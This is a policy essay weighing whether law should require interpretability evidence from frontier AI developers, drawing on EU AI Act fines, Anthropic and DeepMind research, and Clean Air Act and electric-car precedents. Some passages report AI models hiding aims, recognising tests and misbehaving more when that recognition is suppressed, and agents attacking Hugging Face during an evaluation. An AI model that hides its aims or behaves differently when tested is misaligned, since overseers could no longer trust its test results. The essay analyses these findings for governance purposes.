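The 3% comes from Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, which sets the maximum fine for a provider that refuses the Commission access to a general-purpose model. The same maximum applies to several other breaches. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. New York State's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million.

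*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a measure that the Commission has requested, or refuses access to the model. The Commission could perhaps fine Developer B for a misleading answer if B had made its 90% claim in reply to a formal request. But the Commission would first have to show that the claim was misleading, and the Act has no equivalent of clause 4 to help it do so. Developer A would not risk a fine, since the Act does not require good interpretability tools.

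Article 101 punishes deception as severely as the breach it conceals, but Article 99, which covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, punishes it less. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists maximum fines of 3% of turnover for breaking most of the rules and 1% for misleading the authorities. A firm that has broken the rules could therefore face a larger fine for admitting it than for lying about it, unless the authorities discover both the breach and the lie. An interpretability law that relies on firms' own disclosures should avoid this.

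### Small firms and the regulator's own staff

The cost of a test depends little on the size of the firm. If each altered copy cost $25,000 to make and analyse, 80 copies would cost $2 million, which is 0.05% of Developer B's turnover but 10% of the turnover of a $20 million firm. Clause 1 does not apply to most small firms, because few can afford 10²⁵ operations of their own, and a start-up that adapts someone else's model counts only its own training when deciding whether to register. A levy in proportion to turnover would help the small firms that are still covered.

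Sharing tests is a riskier way to save money. New York City lets employers that use the same vendor's software pool their data, and the 18 employer reports Wright and colleagues found included only 13 distinct reports. A pooled audit can be accurate about the software overall but wrong about how it treats one employer's applicants. Small developers that build on the same model could reasonably share the cost of the planted copies, but each would have to search them with its own staff and tools.

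Fines also need adjusting for small firms. Under Article 99, a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum, according to Sorena, a compliance vendor. For a firm with a turnover of €10 million, 3% is €300,000. Article 101 uses the higher of the two, which for this firm would be €15 million, more than its annual turnover. The Commission could impose far less, but a start-up cannot count on it.

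The regulator would need its own staff to check computing totals, plant behaviours, mark the results and repeat some of the developers' analyses, because outside expertise is a poor substitute. New York City's technology office had agreed to help the department judge hiring software, but the department made little use of that help, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can alert its AI Office to dangerous models, as the law firm Freshfields explains, but the AI Office still needs people who can understand and check those alerts.

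Under clause 7, the old thresholds stay in place if the regulator does nothing. If they lapsed after two years instead, the regulator would have to review them, but developers would benefit from delaying the revision. New York City postponed Local Law 144 twice before it took effect, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, so delay is a realistic tactic. The drawback of keeping the old thresholds is that developers might go on passing a test for behaviours that every tool can find.

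## The case that a mandate is premature

The illustrative requirement assumes that a regulator could already write a fair test of how well a developer understands its model. Some of the people who care most about interpretability doubt this.

The best-known statement of this view is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and he bet strongly that one would exist within five to ten years. He called it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how very powerful systems work, but he opposed a law requiring such scans because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

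His own figures support his view. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. A scan required by law in 2025 would therefore have covered at most about 3% of them. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which companies behaved responsibly.

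A premature mandate could also do harm. Amodei warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that overly prescriptive laws might impose tests that waste time without improving safety. He called this "safety theater" and expected it to cause a backlash that would make safety laws in general look silly.

### From disclosure to mandatory tests

By June 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about mandates, though apparently not about interpretability. He said disclosure had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but the risks were now "clearly here", citing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He proposed outside tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He did not mention interpretability in any of the elements he listed.

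The detailed proposal, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), doesn't mention interpretability either. Outside evaluators would receive the developer's unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The proposal does not specify whether access includes weights or activations. Developers would have to describe how they evaluate each risk, but not how they use interpretability, which even Amodei's recommendation a year earlier would have had them disclose.

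Lawmakers have good reason to name risks and leave the methods open. But this is harder to justify for loss of control, where behavioural tests are least reliable. In 2025 Amodei compared looking for deception in a model's behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

### Tools that lost to simpler ones

The best evidence that the tools are not ready comes from a Google DeepMind interpretability team led by Neel Nanda. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting users who ask a model for harmful help.

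Researchers trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

An ordinary probe on the model's activations detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, even on new kinds of prompt. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training prompts. A detector using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, and further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse than one on the originals, which suggests that the copy had lost information about harmful intent.

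The team made autoencoder research a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much effort into it. It did find one use for autoencoders, which revealed that some detectors relied on accidents of formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Nanda co-wrote, got similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods. In December 2025, Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described his team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work that it could check on current ones.

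Not everyone drew the same lesson. The blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* suggests that part of the trouble is automated labelling, which should improve as AI gets better at writing specific descriptions. Smith and colleagues also said that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

These results are a strong argument against a law that requires sparse autoencoders, but they are weaker evidence that interpretability doesn't work, since the winning method also reads a model's activations. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

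The success of probes is narrow, however. The researchers had thousands of prompts they knew to be harmful or harmless, but nobody has a comparable collection of real cases in which a model hid a goal from its developer. In AuditBench, which comes closer to that problem, the best tools did not use the model's activations.

### Frozen methods and scarce researchers

DeepMind's change of direction also shows how quickly a legal list of methods could become outdated. If a legislature had required sparse autoencoders in early 2024 and its law had taken effect two years later, companies would have had to build them a year after one of the leading teams had moved on.

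Amodei says Anthropic has seen a similar problem with its own voluntary safety policy. If a company gives itself a rigid list of requirements, he expects that the ones that matter little may take up 95% of its compliance effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. The 95% seems to be a figure of speech. But he is describing rules that Anthropic wrote for itself and could change whenever it liked, unlike a statute.

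This objection is strong against a rule that names a method but weaker against one that tests results. Under the planted-fault test in the illustrative requirement, a developer could have switched from autoencoders to probes the same week. The test could still entrench certain tools, because developers would favour those that find the kinds of fault on the regulator's list.

Opponents also worry that a mandate would shift researchers from research to compliance when few people can analyse the internals of a frontier model. The amount of research time lost would depend on what the law requires. If an analyst spent 20 hours on each of the 80 altered models in the illustrative test, the work would take 1,600 hours, or nearly one person's working year. That is about 2% of the annual time of a team of 50, but about 30% for a team of three. The regulator would also have to recruit its own experts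 from the same small group of researchers.

### Governing opaque systems by their results

Another objection would hold even if the tools worked. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat in 2025 that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Many effective safeguards, such as filters that check a model's answers before the user sees them, don't require anyone to look inside the model. Kapoor warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system whose internals they do not fully understand. He says that what matters for most technologies is whether they perform reliably in real conditions.

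Dean Ball, who writes about technology policy, doubts that people can fully understand neural networks. In an essay from about 2024 in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he compares them to markets and evolution, which produce order without a designer. He borrows the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run every step. If neural networks are like this, a model that people could fully explain might be much weaker. Ball concludes that rules expecting "perfect explainability" are "unlikely to age well".

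Ball is probably right about perfect explainability, but a system can be irreducible as a whole and still have faults that are easy to state. Nobody could predict every ranking from the hiring software in the earlier examples without running it, yet the statement "it marks down employment gaps" is short, true and easy to check. Ball himself expects engineers to make neural networks "fairly predictable", and a rule about finding particular faults would not require more than that.

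In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad and colleagues turn this kind of objection into a proposal that permission should apply to a particular use and not to a model in general. They call it a fallacy to make evidence about a model's internals the decisive condition for using it. Part of their reasoning is that AI ability is uneven. In an experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one task beyond its ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer.

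The six properties on which they would score each use make up a measure called Verification Coverage.

| Part | Question | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved purpose? | Share of logged queries within the declared scope |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | A check for each output, and the checkers' accuracy as the model approaches their ability |
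| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures after release? | A statistically valid monitoring plan |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named party in the records |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A documented route, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | What would end the use? | Triggers set in advance, a named decision-maker and the time taken to act |

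With each part scored 0 or 1, their rule that a single gap blocks the use becomes

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

If a hospital's AI system for sorting patients has everything except a monitoring plan, its average score is 0.83 but its Verification Coverage is 0, and the hospital may not use it. The example is realistic, since Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States had documents containing a forward-looking study of performance after release.

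They also rate the existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each part. Every sector has at least one low rating, and criminal justice has four. If a low rating counted as 0, the weakest-part rule would block AI in all five sectors. Konrad and colleagues present the ratings as a diagnosis, not a legal judgement, and a careful hospital could make up for weak rules with its own monitoring. Still, their alternative might be at least as demanding as an interpretability mandate.

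The approach is weakest when a model may have hidden aims. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside the model is plausibly the most direct way to detect them, and that this evidence is necessary where it is the "uniquely reliable signal". But they cite Basu and colleagues' clinical study to argue that understanding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct it. Detecting a hidden aim would still be reason enough for a regulator to delay the release, even if nobody could correct the aim.

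Judging a system by its results also works only if it behaves the same way during tests as it does afterwards. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Requiring permission for each use would come too late to prevent some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before there was any use to approve.

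### What developers already do

Developers' own practice has weakened the claim that nobody knows what a mandate should ask for. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun to use mechanistic interpretability in audits of new models before release, looking for deception, scheming, power-seeking and a tendency to behave differently during tests. With each model, the company also publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks that often runs to hundreds of pages.

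The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, gives a good example. Anthropic's researchers found activation patterns linked to the model recognising a test, suppressed them, and ran safety tests again. In some scenarios the altered model misbehaved more often, which suggests that ordinary test results had made it look somewhat safer than it was. Nanda cites this work because simple changes to the activations were more effective than more complex methods. This modest use of interpretability provided information that behavioural tests alone could not, though it doesn't explain how the model works.

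Such audits don't prove that the tools are reliable. Developers may publish only the useful results, and an audit that finds nothing means little unless we know how often the method misses real problems. Brittney Ball, in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), quotes Amodei's admission in September that, in the company's reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The standard disclosure page in the illustrative requirement would narrow that choice, and developers could fill it in without any new science.

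### A method mandate and a duty to show results

Most of these arguments count against a law that tells developers how to study their models, but few support the much broader claim that developers should have no duty. Amodei wanted mandatory disclosure in 2025 and wants mandatory tests now. Konrad and colleagues would require six kinds of safeguard. Ball's essay comes closest to the broader claim, but its stated target is a demand for perfect explanations.

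The immaturity of interpretability methods does not rule out every duty to use them either, because the alternatives are immature too. Anthropic recognises that there is no mature system of independent evaluators, yet its framework would require developers to engage an evaluator within six months of a law passing. It warns that "the cost of waiting for perfect policy is having none during a critical period". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed rules because the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors they depend on mostly do not exist yet. A draft bill in Congress would nevertheless require frontier developers to obtain a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If legislators accept the risk of mandating immature behavioural tests, they need a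 reason other than immaturity to reject interpretability requirements.

There is a strong objection to imposing a pass mark now. The illustrative requirement sets the pass mark at a detection rate clearly above 70%, but the best tool in AuditBench succeeded in only 58% of runs, even under lenient scoring. If every developer failed, each would have to adopt the stricter safeguards, and the test would not distinguish good tools from bad ones. This objection does not apply to requiring developers to take the test and publish their scores.

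Waiting for reliable tools is also risky, as Amodei's own dates show. His 2025 bet implied a dependable scan by some point between 2030 and 2035, but he thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In September 2026 he called for slower progress, partly to give interpretability time to catch up, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But a two-year delay would move the arrival of such AI only to 2028 or 2029, so unless the research moves faster than he bet, a legislature that waits for a dependable scan will not have one by then.

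## The case that a mandate would speed progress

How soon developers can build a dependable scan depends partly on how much they spend on it. Supporters of a mandate think developers spend too little, and that in the meantime behavioural tests cannot establish whether a model has hidden aims.

### Why developers may underinvest

Suppose a study of how models learn to hide their aims would cost $10 million. The developer that paid for it would gain $4 million from fixing its own models sooner. If it published the findings, its rivals would gain $12 million in total, and people spared harm from faulty models would gain $20 million. The study would be worth $36 million overall, but no developer would spend $10 million to gain $4 million.

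Two separate problems cause this. The rivals' gain is a spillover, which tempts each company to free ride by waiting for another to do the research. The public's gain is an externality, an effect on people outside the transaction. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, reviews how governments have handled both problems in pollution control. They use regulation to address the externality, and research grants, tax credits and patents to address the free riding.

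The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have weaker reasons to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and may lose customers to less careful rivals if they delay a release for more testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory safety research is likely to be undersupplied because it has high upfront costs and others can use the results.

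Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled the industry mathematically and found that the developer of a language model may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Competition generally pushed firms that build products on the language model to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. This suggests that any underinvestment is worst at the developer, which for closed models is the only firm able to study the weights.

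None of this shows how large the shortage of interpretability research is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that companies' own research teams have contributed much of the field's progress. DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders isn't good evidence of underinvestment either, since its team switched to methods that had worked better. Underinvestment is plausible on theoretical grounds, but nobody knows how much more research a mandate would have to produce to correct it.

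### A voluntary pilot for evidence about internals

The second half of the case relies on Seth and Sankarapu's point that test records cannot show whether a model has a well-hidden aim. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when outsiders cannot reproduce the check or the evidence does not support the conclusion.

In one review of 21 laws, codes and guidelines, the reviewers judged that none relied only on claims that outside evaluators can currently check. Their judgment depends on their own reading of what evidence each document presumes, and they compared only four of the 21 with the original legal text.

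Despite the paper's strong title, Seth and Sankarapu do not ask for a mandate. They want lawmakers to state what behavioural tests can establish, and they want evaluators to add evidence about internals to their existing voluntary agreements. Their pilot would work like this:

1. The developer makes a testable claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons.
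2. It supplies a probe that detects such requests, an experiment showing which parts of the model produce the refusals, and a comparison showing that these parts or the probe's signal emerged during safety training.
3. An independent body sets minimum results beforehand. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 on new scenarios involving concealment, and disabling the parts must reduce refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations.
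4. An outside verifier repeats the work inside a secure enclave, with a fixed computing budget of perhaps one day on a single high-end chip.
5. The verifier publishes the outcome, even if it could not reproduce the results.

They suggest that by 2028 a developer could attach a certificate with these figures to its filing under Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Enclaves can already handle the probes and smaller experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full experiments are still a goal for models with more than 405 billion parameters, which regulators worry about most.

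The minimum for the probe is also too low. If its scores follow the bell curves in the earlier example of cyberattack requests, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 misses half of the real cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. A more basic problem is that the pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can settle with a set of test cases. That includes the claim that a model refuses to help with weapons but not the claim that it has no hidden aim, so the certificate would leave out the kind of claim that motivated the proposal.

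Seth and Sankarapu answer several objections. One is that better behavioural tests would be enough, as in aviation. They reply that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, whereas frontier AI has no comparable limits. Another objection is that the tools are immature, which they address by making the pilot voluntary. Some people see access as the real problem, but Seth and Sankarapu say that the voluntary access evaluators already have produces almost entirely behavioural evidence. Others prefer AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model resists them. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits the risk only while the safeguards hold, and provides no evidence about the model's aims.

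They consider the remaining objection the strongest. A probe can give the same result every time without reflecting how the model works, so regulators might replace one weak assurance with another that looks more scientific. They would therefore require three kinds of evidence that must agree. But the same developer would produce all three from the same model, and the verifier would rerun the developer's own code, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

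If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. They would also revise their position if behavioural tests began to catch hidden aims routinely within two or three years. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), an earlier paper from the same lab, comes closer to supporting a mandate. It suggests that audits, public benchmarks and legal mandates together could align companies' financial incentives with safety. Some of the best historical evidence on whether firms respond to rules in this way comes from cars.

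### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

A technology-forcing rule requires a result that current technology cannot deliver, to make firms develop technology that can. The American Clean Air Act of 1970, for example, required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90% by 1976.

Car buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, since most of the benefit went to other people. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* reports that in 1970 even the president of the Society for Automotive Engineers wrote that regulation would have to shape the market. Carmakers were less supportive. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* quotes Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warning that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles".

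The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for only one year. It first refused, but a federal appeals court told it to reconsider because, in the court's view, wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one. The table combines figures from the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) and Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

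| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Original target for 1975 (nitrogen oxides: 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limit for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interim limit for 1975, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Limit by 1981, after Congress amended the Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The interim limits were a compromise. The EPA expected carmakers to need catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones, on every new passenger car in California, about a tenth of the national market. Most models elsewhere could comply without them. The agency worried that parts shortages and assembly faults could stop production if the whole industry adopted a new device at once. Under the compromise, every manufacturer would first learn to make the converters on a small scale.

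Catalytic converters entered production in 1975, and a more advanced type that also treats nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. The industry met the original limits for two pollutants five or six years late. Congress relaxed the third limit, for nitrogen oxides, and did not order a further 60% cut until 1990. That cut, due by 1994, brought the limit back to about the original 0.4 grams per mile. Lee and colleagues report that their earlier research found the rules drove innovation in emission control.

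They compare this with a rule from the same period that required automatic crash protection, in effect airbags, in front seats by 1973. The same companies opposed both rules, but airbags progressed much more slowly, and experts consider that rule a failure. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute much of the difference to how the agencies implemented the rules. The EPA needed Congress to approve any long delay, while the road safety agency could postpone its own deadline. Lee and colleagues think this explanation overlooks how hard each technology was to develop.

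### California's electric cars

In 1990 California's Air Resources Board ordered large carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles, in practice mostly electric cars. According to TransportPolicy.net's *California*, the quota was 2% of the cars they produced for sale in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003.

The batteries were not good enough. In 1996 the board dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, after negotiating an agreement with seven carmakers. In 2001 it reduced the requirement starting in 2003 to between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). A court then put the rules on hold for several years. Hart considers this a case of overreach, which produced a decade of lobbying and litigation but few new vehicles. Legal Planet (2024) is slightly more favorable, noting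 that the rule may have prompted General Motors to build the EV1, an early electric car.

From 2005 the board also gave carmakers credit for hybrids, which combine a battery with a petrol engine. Resources for the Future, a research institute, says this period improved the batteries and motors that all-electric cars later needed. The first all-electric cars to sell on a commercial scale appeared around 2011, and the board then tightened the rules from 2018. In the third quarter of 2025, 22 years after the original deadline for 10%, zero-emission vehicles made up 29.1% of new car purchases in California (Daily Bruin, 2025).

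It is hard to say how much of this the mandate caused, because the state also paid buyers rebates of up to $9,000, and phone and laptop makers had their own reasons to want better batteries. The mandate probably helped, but a regulator that needed the technology by 2003 would have been badly disappointed.

### Whether interpretability meets the conditions

Hart lists twelve conditions that make firms more likely to innovate in response to a rule, but stresses that none guarantees innovation. The four that matter most for an interpretability mandate are a measurable target, a plausible engineering route, a credible penalty and room to adjust.

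The EPA could measure a car's exhaust in grams per mile. The closest equivalent for interpretability is a developer's score on finding planted faults. Regulators can measure that score, but it may not predict success with natural faults, so interpretability only partly meets this condition. A vaguer standard would not solve the problem. Hart reports that rules requiring the "best available" technology have sometimes spread existing methods without encouraging firms to improve on them. The words "state-of-the-art" in the EU's code of practice could have the same effect.

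Whether engineers have a clear way to meet a mandate depends on what the law demands. Research on the catalytic converter had begun in the 1950s, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, and by 1973 Ford and General Motors thought a limited introduction was feasible. Probes that detect known kinds of harmful request are similarly advanced, since they already work well and mostly need testing at scale. Finding any hidden aim in a frontier model is more like building an affordable electric car in 1990. Several approaches look promising, but nobody knows which will succeed or when. A mandate for probes might work within a few years, while a deadline for finding hidden aims would probably be postponed repeatedly.

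Current law meets the penalty condition least well, since hardly any law requires interpretability evidence. A severe penalty alone would not fix this, because companies may not believe it will be imposed. The threat to stop car production was hard to believe because the industry accounted for 16% of American national output, according to a 1975 Congressional Record. Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2008), in *Regulator credibility*, cite research suggesting that Chrysler may have held back on research because it doubted that the EPA would enforce the Act, while Ford and General Motors invested heavily. A government might be just as reluctant to ban a leading AI company's main product. Stricter safeguards, as in the illustrative requirement, are a more believable penalty because they are easier to impose.

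Legislators can leave room to adjust, but if delays are too easy to get, firms will spend their money lobbying for them. The Clean Air Act handled this well by granting a carmaker a one-year suspension only if it had made "all good faith efforts", the delay was in the public interest, and the carmaker showed that no effective technology was available. A study by the National Academy of Sciences also had to support that last finding. An interpretability law could apply the same tests to a developer that misses the pass mark.

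Regulators can adjust a rule sensibly only if they know what is possible, and companies may mislead them by understating or overstating it. Carmakers said the 1975 limits were unachievable. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI rules by claiming that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, which Sharkey and colleagues call false. The EPA obtained evidence through public hearings and subpoenas. The hearings were especially valuable because a legal settlement barred the carmakers from sharing their emissions research with one another, according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*. An AI regulator that published every developer's test scores could serve a similar purpose.

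### Funding, procurement and prizes

A government can also encourage interpretability without requiring anything from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government fund interpretability research through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy successful tools. It also recommends that the government sign research agreements with companies and specialist groups to find and fix weaknesses in AI systems for high-stakes uses, and that agencies favour interpretable systems when they buy AI.

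The last measure could work by adding a charge to the price of a poorly understood system. If an agency were choosing between a $10 million interpretable system and a $9 million opaque one, adding $2 million to the opaque system's price for the risk would lead it to choose the interpretable one. But someone has to decide which system is interpretable, and the seller of the hiring software would submit its forty-page report as proof. The memo acknowledges that ranking systems this way is difficult today and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could develop metrics.

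Prizes can avoid this problem by paying only for measured results. For example, the government could promise $20 million for the first tool that finds 80% of the planted faults in a secret set of models with no more than 5% false alarms. If no tool succeeded, the government would pay only for the test. A public library of models with planted faults would also help universities and small companies that cannot afford to make their own.

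Without a mandate, grants and prizes can pay for tools, but they give a developer no reason to use those tools on its own models and publish a bad result. The strongest precedent combined funding with a mandate. In the 1970s, the EPA required power stations to remove sulphur dioxide from their smoke and helped pay for three pilot plants to test competing equipment. Hart credits that research with bringing the cost far below the industry's forecasts.

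The US government has started to provide this funding. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, called for a programme to advance interpretability, AI control and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research funding agency, and the National Science Foundation announced it as AI Forge on 1 June 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) says that many important problems remain underexplored because they "lack immediate commercial applications", which is essentially the underinvestment argument. The programme also aims to make these problems less risky for frontier companies to invest in (DARPA, 2026).

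AI Forge began with a report and a request for information, and the launch funded no research. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a blog post from a grant-services vendor, puts the planned projects at $750,000 to $3 million each and counts 15 research challenges in the report. One project per challenge at the highest figure would cost $45 million across all three fields. By comparison, NSF and Nvidia together committed $152 million to open AI models and infrastructure for science. That may also help interpretability researchers, who can study an open model's weights without asking a developer for access.
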